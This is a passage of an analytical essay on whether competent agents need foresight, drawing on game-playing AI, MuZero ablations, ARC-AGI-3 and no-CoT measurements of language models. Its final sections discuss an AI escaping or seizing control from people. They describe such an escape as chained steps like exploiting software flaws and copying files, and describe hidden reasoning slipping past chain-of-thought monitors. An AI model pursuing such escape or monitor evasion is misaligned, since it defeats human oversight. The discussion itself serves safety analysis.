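When P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.71 for goals with two steps, 0.10 for 51 steps and 0.03 for 501. For an agent with δ = 0.5, the error is still at most 0.14 for 51 steps. Rare events are harder to recover because the error can be large relative to their probability. If P is 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent with 51 steps is 0.02, which is twice P.

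Richens and colleagues extract the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. For example, suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to pull it 100 times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these options. A perfect agent picks the more likely option, which is "more than k" when k is 69 and "at most k" when k is 70. The point where it switches indicates that the lever works about 70% of the time.

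They tested a similar procedure on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem shows that the result does not extend to myopic agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent can be perfect while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. For example, it needs to learn that pulling a lever is the best way to open a door, but it doesn't need to learn whether the lever works 10% or 90% of the time.

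A chess network plans beyond the next ply in the sense that its training rewards the final result, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because its only goal is to win. Nobody can instruct it to lose a rook on purpose or to get its king to a8, so the extraction can't get the data it needs from the network's policy. Chess and Sokoban also violate the assumption that every state stays reachable, because a captured piece doesn't return and a box in a corner stays there. StarCraft II and Dota 2 violate the assumption that the agent observes the full state.

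Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the policy contains the information in a model. Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A set of heuristics large enough to achieve all the required goals would satisfy the theorem as a planner would, because one could recover the same probabilities from its choices.

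## Whether search and simulation during training count as foresight

A defender of the premise could argue that the foresight behind DeepMind's chess transformer came from Stockfish's earlier search. How well this defence applies to other systems depends on the source of each system's training signal.

### Where prediction entered training

| Source of the training signal | Systems | What generated possible futures |
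|---|---|---|
| The agent's own search, using the rules | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero | The agent, before its training moves |
| Another program's search | DeepMind's chess transformer | Stockfish, for every legal move |
| A model that the agent learned | DreamerV3, MuZero, EfficientZero | The agent, in imagined play or in a search |
| Human play | First stages of AlphaGo and AlphaStar, Badanin's chess model | Presumably the players, in their heads |
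| Trial and error | DQN, Agent57, OpenAI Five, DeepNash | Nothing |

Some systems belong in more than one row. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human players and then improved by playing. Gato was trained mostly to imitate specialist agents that had learned by reinforcement, so much of its skill comes indirectly from trial and error.

People can also contribute foresight without playing. OpenAI Five earned small rewards for gold because its designers had predicted that gold helps a team win. The Generals.io policy had no such help, since it was rewarded only for the result of the game.

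The last row is harder to apply when an agent trains in a simulator. Dota 2 is a program that computes what each action leads to, so OpenAI Five trained inside a perfect world model. But the agent had to commit to an action before the program computed the result, and it could not take the action back. AlphaZero uses the rules of chess both to generate many positions that it compares and discards, and to carry out the move it then plays.

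Go-Explore is harder to classify. When it restores saved states, it can try one continuation, go back, try another and keep the better one. This amounts to searching the game itself throughout training, even though the program never predicts an action's result before taking it. The version that has to play its way back to earlier states cannot do this, so it belongs with trial and error.

### Selection and control

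The AI safety researcher Abram Demski draws a distinction in *Selection vs Control* that helps here. A selection process can generate any option, get feedback on it and try again, and only its final output matters. Natural selection works like this, and so do most optimisation algorithms. A control process takes a single path, and every step on it counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple world model and still steer by a formula, without comparing plans. (Demski is not sure that real missiles work this way.)

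A chess program with search does both control and selection, because it controls one game and selects each move by trying out many. Demski writes that putting search inside a controller is the best known way to make it very powerful, and that people often use a selection process to build a controller.

Every search-free network, including DQN and AlphaZero's raw network, is a controller when it plays, and training selected its weights by trying, measuring and adjusting. AlphaZero's training also used search to select each move, and only this search generated possible futures. Adjusting the weights doesn't require generating futures, because it can use the results of games that have already happened.

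### Two views of a trained policy

Beren Millidge supplies the vocabulary for the view that training moved foresight and did not remove it. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge separates two ways to find a good action. A direct optimiser works out an answer to each situation s when it arises:

a = the action that maximises J(s, a),

where J scores actions. Tree search is the standard example. An amortised optimiser instead learns a function f from examples of situations and good answers. It picks the weights θ that minimise

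Σ loss(f(sᵢ; θ), aᵢ),

and from then on it plays f(s; θ). Building the examples is expensive, but each later answer is cheap, so the cost spreads over many uses.

Stockfish took about 8,864 days, or 766 million seconds, to label the chess transformer's training data. It took roughly 1.5 seconds to search every legal move in a position, so in the same time it could have chosen about 510 million moves during play. At 40 moves a game, the network has to play nearly 13 million games to save as much engine time as the labeling used, even without counting the compute needed to train and run it.

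On this view, a policy resembles a printed tide table, which a sailor can use without calculating anything but which is useful only because someone else did the calculations. The quality of the stored answers matters a great deal. Noam Brown, who built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, told the podcast No Priors that networks trained on huge collections of human chess and Go games fall short of expert play because they do no planning. Yet DeepMind's transformer plays well without search, so those networks probably fall short in large part because of the weaker play they learned from.

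A tide table lists predictions made in advance, but a policy network must also choose moves in positions that were never searched during training. Most positions in a new game were not in the training data, so the network has to generalise from the moves that past searches favoured in other positions.

The opposing view is based on the finished system. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one learned them from searches and the other got them by luck. They would play every game identically, so how they got their weights is irrelevant if the question is what a competent agent needs in order to act.

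On this view, the training history doesn't have to contain foresight either. An agent in Pong can begin with random movements, and training can make the ones that came before it scored more likely. Nothing in this process has to represent a future screen. Demski gives plants as an example outside machine learning, since they achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target.

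Learning from consequences after they happen differs from predicting them, though a defender might correctly answer that trying an action a million times is another way to find out its consequences. If both count as foresight, the premise means little more than that skill must come from somewhere, and an AI system trained by trial and error could satisfy it as easily as DQN does.

The claim that foresight was moved into training holds for the strongest chess and Go networks but not for DQN or OpenAI Five. The word "amortised" can obscure this difference, because Millidge also applies it to model-free reinforcement learning, where no planner did the planning in advance and the agent has to learn from substitutes for solved positions, such as the Bellman target.

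Millidge also concludes that amortised agents have a ceiling. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best answer, while an amortised one only matches the answers in its data. A perfect copy of the transformer's teacher would be rated 2,711, like the teacher. AlphaZero avoids this limit because its teacher, the search, improves along with the network. A reader commented on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that extra computation can be used to make more data.

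Millidge also expects amortised agents to be safer, because they tend to repeat the kinds of behaviour that training rewarded, while a planner with enough computation can do something entirely new. Another reader objected that modelling a set of examples can still be harmful, since the examples could include almost any behaviour, and that developers may end up with networks that do their own optimising. Millidge thought powerful search inside a fixed number of layers was unlikely but possible. Researchers later found plans inside the Sokoban agent, which is a concrete example of planning within a network, although that network is recurrent.

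### What planning contributes to MuZero

AlphaZero-style systems trained with search, but that alone does not show how much they needed it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured this for MuZero by switching its search on and off in three places: calculating the answers the network learns from, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves in the final test. They used eight tasks, including 9-by-9 Go, Sokoban, two Atari games and control of three simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

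| Search for learning targets | Search for training moves | Search in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search during training nearly doubled the median score, and search during testing added about ten points. In training, search gave the network better targets to learn from and better moves, which led it to more useful situations. Go, Sokoban and a running task gained more from the targets, and the other five tasks gained more from the moves. Only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search during testing.

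These results fit the view that foresight was moved from play to training, but looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban. The one-step version still uses the learned model a little, although Hamrick and colleagues note that model-free methods could do the same job. They conclude that some of these tasks may not require a model for strong final performance.

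Accurate lookahead was also of little use without accurate evaluation of the positions it reached. In one experiment, Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the real simulator, so that every predicted state was correct, and had them search all moves evenly instead of favouring those the policy recommended. Performance collapsed because the value network had learned from positions that the policy tends to reach, and its estimates were poor for the unfamiliar positions that the even search reached. In Sokoban, the agent would have done much better by following its policy without searching.

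Hamrick and colleagues found only modest support for LeCun's narrower claim that prediction matters most in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then hurt. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but it levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would achieve. All of these results come from one family of agents, each trained on a single task with little hidden information.

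### Exchanging training for search

The Hex result from Jones gives an exchange rate between the two: ten times the training for about fifteen times less search. To do without a search of N positions, training must therefore grow by a factor of

K = N^(log 10 / log 15) ≈ N^0.85.

Jones's agents normally searched 64 positions per move, and 64^0.85 is about 34. The fastest agent on the 9-by-9 board learned to play almost perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card. By this rule, a network would need about 34 times as long, or around 100 hours, to learn to play equally well without search.

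Training a network to need less search takes little compute in absolute terms, but it takes many moves to save as much compute as the training used. On Jones's fitted curve, perfect play requires roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations of training, and a network capable of it needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. The extra training uses 33 times the original amount of compute and saves 63 evaluations per move. If the network stays the same size, the savings equal the extra training compute after about 17 billion moves.

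The extra training also involves more search, because Jones's agents searched 64 positions before each training move. The network learns to play without search by copying many more searches during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, cautions that scaling laws are patterns within one controlled family of experiments.

Poker gave a far steeper rate. Brown's early programs sorted similar hands into groups, called buckets, and stored one strategy for each. Research groups competed for years by using more buckets and longer training. In 2015 Brown's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands, according to Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

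Brown told No Priors he was struck during that match that the program had trained for two months on about a thousand processors and then acted instantly, while the professionals stopped to think in difficult spots. His later analysis found that adding search would improve the program as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger. Three years of work on scaling had made them about 100 times larger. In January 2017 a new program with search beat four top professionals decisively.

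The table gives exploitability in smaller poker games, as measured by Brown and Sandholm in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Exploitability is how much a perfect opponent would win on average, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower is better. The last column shows their strongest method.

| Game | Buckets | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
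| Flop hold'em, small version | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Flop hold'em, small version | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the flop game, a 200-bucket strategy with search nearly matched one with 150 times as many buckets and no search. In the turn game, it was three times harder to exploit than a strategy with 100 times as many buckets. But in a larger version of the flop game, a simpler search method raised the exploitability of the 30,000-bucket strategy from 41 to 397. The right play in poker depends partly on what the opponent could have won by acting differently earlier, and a search that ignores this can make play much worse.

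Search probably gained so much in poker because buckets treat different hands as identical, and search can restore the distinctions. A neural network loses fewer distinctions, so search has less to restore. Brown acknowledged in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the methods for poker and Go were specific to those games. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he added that extra thinking helps only a system that is already fairly capable, since a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years and get no better. The failed searches in Sokoban are consistent with that claim.

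Brown's argument is a strong reason to build agents that search. It is weaker support for the premise that competence requires foresight, because if search is equivalent to some amount of extra training, an agent with less foresight can compensate by training more. Some games may require an absurd amount of extra training, but neither Hex nor poker shows a point at which competence without search becomes impossible.

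### Whether a value is a prediction

A value like DQN's is a prediction in the weak sense that it estimates an outcome, but it doesn't describe how that outcome will come about. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, a chess position valued at 0.5 may be a certain draw or a position that either side is equally likely to win.

MuZero's model predicts more than a single value but less than a full next state. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, describes the model as predicting only the aspects of the future that matter for planning.

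An accurate forecast of the outcome does not guarantee good decisions. Brown and Sandholm simplified flop hold'em to 0.02% of its size and solved the simplified game. In that solution, the second player's advantage was 35 thousandths of a big blind per hand, close to the true value of 37. Yet a perfect opponent could win 112 thousandths per hand against the solution's strategy for the first player.

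An agent doesn't need a value estimate to act. AlphaStar uses its value estimate only in training, and a network trained to copy moves may never have produced one. Some agents therefore play well without predicting consequences, even in the weak sense of estimating a value.

### Changing the goal

A value also measures success at one particular goal. Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to see whether an animal depends on such a fixed measure. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill elsewhere. When the rat returns, the lever delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn the food's new worth by pressing it. A rat that now presses less must be connecting the lever with the food and the food's current worth. After long training, rats more often press as much as before, out of habit.

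According to Millidge's summary of the research, people act almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

A small maze shows what the test would reveal about artificial agents. An agent starts at a fork, with room A to the left and room B to the right. In room A, the left door leads to cheese and the right door to nothing. In room B, the left door leads to water and the right door to crumbs. During training, cheese is worth 10, water 6 and crumbs 2, so every agent learns to go left twice. Then cheese becomes worth 0, and the agents must choose again without further practice.

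| Agent | What it uses to choose | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | "Left, then left" | Cheese | 0 |
| Action-values | Left is worth 10, right is worth 6 | Cheese | 0 |
| One-step search | A map and the old values of the rooms | Room A, then nothing of worth | 0 |
| Full search | A map and the new worth of each item | Water | 6 |
| Policy with the goal as an input | The instruction "water" | Water | 6 |

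The action-value agent would recover slowly with practice. If it always takes the highest-valued action and moves each value a tenth of the way to its target, it makes 14 worthless trips before it first turns right. The value of the cheese door falls on every visit, but the value of going left at the start falls only as updates carry that drop back.

The one-step searcher has a perfect map but fails because it scores the rooms by their value under the old goal. AlphaZero would have the same problem if someone changed the aim of chess. Its search would generate the right positions, but its value network would score them by the old aim, except where the search reached the end of the game. MuZero could do even worse. Its model learned only to predict rewards, values and moves, so its hidden states may not distinguish cheese from another item worth 10. A model that predicts the screen, like SimPLe's,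 would still show the cheese, and a planner could attach a new value to it.

A fixed value function can easily serve some new goals. A programmer could make the DeepMind chess transformer play to lose by having it pick the move with the lowest win percentage instead of the highest. This should work against an opponent who is trying to win. But nobody could calculate from win percentages how to keep a queen on the board for as long as possible, whereas a search could pursue that goal once someone rewrote its scoring.

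The last agent in the table passes the test without search. It trained with many goals and received each one as an input, as Go-Explore's returning policy does, so "water" is another familiar situation. A fair test has to use a goal that was not part of the training. If a policy can handle a wide enough range of goals, the theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that it contains the information in a world model, whether or not it uses that information to plan. Hamrick and colleagues changed the mazes but kept the reward, so their experiments do not show how MuZero would do if the goal changed.

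The maze also shows a drawback of storing a search's choices without the reasons for them. The choices may be enough to win the game, but they are useless for a goal that wasn't part of the search. An agent like this can therefore be skilled but hard to redirect. If people want something else, it will keep competently pursuing the old goal until they retrain it.

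## Whether results from games carry over to open-world AI agents

The aim of chess never changes, so nobody needs to redirect a chess program. Games help a search-free policy in several other ways, but an AI agent that manages a company's servers or answers its email lacks many of these advantages.

### What games provide

A policy can rely on what worked in training as long as the rules stay fixed. If a rule changes, the policy keeps choosing actions that suit the old one until further training updates its weights. A search program given the new rule can at least generate the correct positions immediately, though its value network may misjudge them.

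Games are easy to reset, so a mistake in training wastes only a little computing time. Go-Explore scored far more in Montezuma's Revenge when it could restore saved states than when it had to play its way back to them. An agent that deletes the wrong database can't restore an earlier state. It has to learn from a simulator, which is never exactly right, or from records of earlier mistakes, which bring the problems of offline learning.

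Games have a clear score that training can improve. Most jobs don't, so developers use a substitute, such as a person's approval, and training makes the agent good at earning that substitute. OpenAI Five's small rewards for gold were also a substitute, but anyone could check whether they led to more wins.

Practice is nearly unlimited in a simulator, where OpenAI Five played more each day than a person could in a lifetime. Less practice is sometimes enough, since BBF roughly matched the human reference score after two hours of play per Atari game. But those games award points often, and BBF replayed each step hundreds of times to learn from it, which is impossible for an event that has never happened.

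Finally, games against ordinary opponents produce positions much like those a network trained on. An opponent who looks for unfamiliar positions can beat it, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Some real work has most of these advantages. A programming task often comes with automated tests, a copy of the software that the agent can restore in seconds, and a huge supply of examples. A hacking exercise on a simulated network has similar advantages, including a clear test of success, which is whether the agent gets in. LeCun exempts coding and mathematics from his criticism, but they are among the activities that most resemble games.

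### Chess positions that training left out

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests how a search-free network handles unfamiliar boards. The researchers trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench positions to predict Stockfish's preferred move. Before training, they removed every position that showed signs of a pawn promotion, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up about 2.5 million positions, less than half a percent of the total.

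They then tested the network on positions of the kind they had removed, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards where White has up to 4 rooks and 15 knights. The program did not exclude illegal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
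| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The rules the network had learned mostly carried over to the unusual puzzles. Its only illegal moves there involved pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king. It still chose a legal move in 338 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece.

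The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge. In puzzles, where only one move works, the network did almost as well with unusual pieces as with ordinary ones. In other positions several moves may be good, and a player with three queens can often win in many ways, so disagreeing with Stockfish need not be a mistake. The top-ten figure for Chess960, however, overstates how good the moves were. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and neither Stockfish nor the network ever chose a one-square pawn move, which leaves about 12.

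Whole games are a better measure. The network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of the six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, where its rating relative to the average of its opponents was about 240 points lower. On Lichess, where it played people as well as bots, it was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Those ratings come from separate pools, but Mészáros and colleagues plausibly suggest that the results differ because people also lose their memorised openings when the pieces are shuffled, while Stockfish searches as before. How well a policy seems to transfer therefore depends partly on whether its opponents have the same weakness.

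The largest change was Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing everything, so a network playing Black has a goal it never trained for. The network came last, behind even the weakest engine, and its Lichess rating of 1178 put it above only 8.4% of players. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but its results table shows 76 for both colours combined.) Its better record as Black is probably due in part to a lucky choice of variant, because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too.

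This network was fairly weak. It solved only 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles in full, and it was trained to predict Stockfish's preferred move, the target from which DeepMind's networks learned the least. A stronger network might adapt better, although DeepMind's small action-value network also had a much lower rating in Chess960.

### Changed Atari games and generated levels

Atari agents cope worse than people with small changes to a game. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced modified versions of the games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) expanded the collection to more than 200 variations. Some only change the colours, and others make the game simpler. People adapt to most of the variations without trouble, but the trained agents largely failed.

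*HackAtari* shows that the modified games are not too hard to learn, since agents trained on them from the start mastered the changes. The failures come from moving a finished policy to a game it did not train on, even an easier one. They are evidence that the agents learned something too specific to the original game. A planner would not necessarily do better, because a world model learned from the original game could also be wrong about the new one.

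Training on more varied games helps. In Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI released in 2019, a program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. Agents that trained on a few hundred levels usually did much worse on new ones, and in some games it took around 10,000 levels to close the gap. The Sokoban agent, which also trained on generated levels, solved 99% of new ones without a built-in search. Varied training can therefore prepare an agent for new situations, but only if they differ in ways that the designers chose to vary. In Procgen's maze game, for example, the layout changes but the agent's goal stays the same.

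### Language-model agents in games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that removes several of the usual advantages. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 semi-private for official tests, and 55 private for a competition. Later levels of a game recombine what the earlier ones introduced.

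The score rewards learning quickly. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, it compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more:

score = Σ l · min(1.15, (h/a)²) / Σ l.

Here l is the level number, h is the human baseline and a is the agent's action count. The upper sum covers only the levels the agent completes, and the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has three levels, and the agent matches the human baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and fails the third. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%.

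Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the program that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's score with and without an elaborate harness, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers two simpler ones. The newest scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

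| System | Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Official test | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model alone | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nvidia's harness | Public | 85.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard, keeps only its own notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps its reasoning between moves | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Keeps its reasoning between moves | Official result | 100% |
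| Tufa Labs | Competition winner | Competition | 72.56% |

GPT-6 Astra also learned with less experience than people. With the second harness and maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, and by that standard these results count against his view of language models.

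They don't show that a system can get by in new situations without prediction, because these agents predict a great deal.

### Written reasoning as look-ahead

Most frontier agents reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. If an agent writes that pushing the left block would trap it and so it should push the right one first, it has generated a future situation, judged it and changed its choice. The text serves as a search without a tree of positions, and like other searches it can run longer when the problem is hard.

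In ARC-AGI-3 the look-ahead is often explicit. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand for the objects, the rules and the remaining steps. One plan listed which arm of a mechanism to extend, which to retract and which to shorten, in that order. Astra wrote game simulators, search algorithms and planners when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to model the patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened.

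In Nvidia's harness, agents submit each batch of actions with a stated prediction, and in 22 of the 25 games they saved a world model as working code. The harness also adds a memory, so the world models don't account for all of the rise from 13.3% to 85.1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, Tycho, that scored 100% on the public games and can also plan with an executable world model, which it tests by trying to disprove it.

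Astra's runs with its reasoning setting at "none" seem to be evidence against this, but they are not comparable to a chess network's single pass. Astra still scored 96.7% with the harness that preserves earlier work and 35.2% with the standard one. However, that setting may not stop a model from planning in the notes or messages it writes between moves, and ARC Prize does not separately analyse what Astra wrote in those runs.

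### What language models can do without writing

A cleaner test is to have a model answer immediately and check that it produced no reasoning first. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did early work of this kind on mathematics problems. Redwood's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends this work to 43 benchmarks. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

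For GPT-5.5 the horizon without written reasoning was about 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* repeats the measurement on 37 of the benchmarks, in 31 of which the answer is a single token. Some of the accuracy figures are:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
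| Logic-grid puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and improved least on some puzzles where each step depends on many earlier ones.

Converting these figures into a time horizon is much less reliable. Astra got nearly everything right on ten benchmarks, so too few hard tasks remain to show where its ability runs out. The usual method gives 2.5 hours, with an enormous margin of error. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks it had saturated gave 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

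A reader objected that nobody knows Astra would score zero on tasks of two hours or more, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. An appendix to the post puts the median horizon at only 2 to 3 minutes across the 16 benchmarks that each give a usable estimate, and the horizon for chess puzzles at about a minute. That median is surely too low for the whole set because it leaves out everything Astra finds easy. The accuracy table is better evidence of progress than any of these horizons.

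Part of the improvement seems to come from ordinary progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Some design changes also help. The same source mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. If so, Astra repeats computation, as the Sokoban network does before each move.

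Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model's design allows between points where people can read the result. All the computation in a chess transformer's single pass is hidden in this sense. A language model that writes out its reasoning passes it through readable text at every word, although producing each word still takes a full pass of hidden computation.

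Meaningless text can also help. When the researchers followed each mathematics problem with the numbers from 1 to 500, which describe no future situation, Astra's score rose by about 12 points. The extra positions let the model do more computation, though the unusual prompt could have affected it in another way.

These tests come closer than ARC-AGI-3 to showing what a language model can do as a policy without search. But they can't show that the model answers without prediction, because it could represent future moves internally, as Leela and the Sokoban agent do.

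### The argument about danger

LeCun's premise that an agent must explicitly predict consequences to pursue a goal competently is false for activities the agent has practised enough. DQN playing Pong and OpenAI Five playing Dota 2 are examples, and LeCun's own Mode-1 would be another. An AI system could therefore be dangerous at something it had practised heavily, such as breaking into computers, even if LeCun were right about what it can't predict.

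A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that prediction matters most in unfamiliar situations. An AI system that tried to take control from people would face such a situation. It could not reset the world after a failed attempt, people would change their defences, and no training run would have scored it on a real attempt. Millidge's view of amortised agents supports this claim, because he expects them to repeat the kinds of behaviour that training rewarded. The Horde games and the modified Atari games also support it, because skill dropped sharply once the conditions changed.

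One reply is that broad training leaves fewer situations that are new to the model. Adam Brown made a similar point against LeCun, citing Olympiad problems that models had solved without having seen them before. An attempt to escape human control would be new as a whole, but it might consist of steps a model has practised many times, such as finding a software flaw, writing a persuasive message and copying files.

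LeCun's response to this is that developers can't train a model for every situation it will meet. A model that has practised separate steps also doesn't necessarily combine them into a plan. Decision Transformer often failed to join the first half of one route to the second half of another, and Gato gained little from learning hundreds of tasks together. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. That limits how much we can infer from those games about messier work, though an agent that falls short as an employee can still do serious harm.

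The other reply is to give up the search-free policy. When a deployed agent's learned responses don't fit a situation, it can stop and deliberate, in text or by writing a simulator. Astra's tested models of unfamiliar games are direct evidence against LeCun's second premise, that current systems can't predict what their actions will do. A sceptic can still object that those games are tidy. ARC Prize itself says that their deterministic rules and closed-ended goals do not represent the complexity of the real world, where an agent would have to predict what people will do.

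People can at least check reasoning that a model writes out. Redwood Research warns that a model able to reason extensively without writing could plan something dangerous where monitors can't easily catch it. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve. Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how serious this problem already is. One argued that, with even four minutes of hidden planning, a person could consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too short to plan an ambitious project or evade good monitors if AI companies are moderately competent, but doubted that they are.
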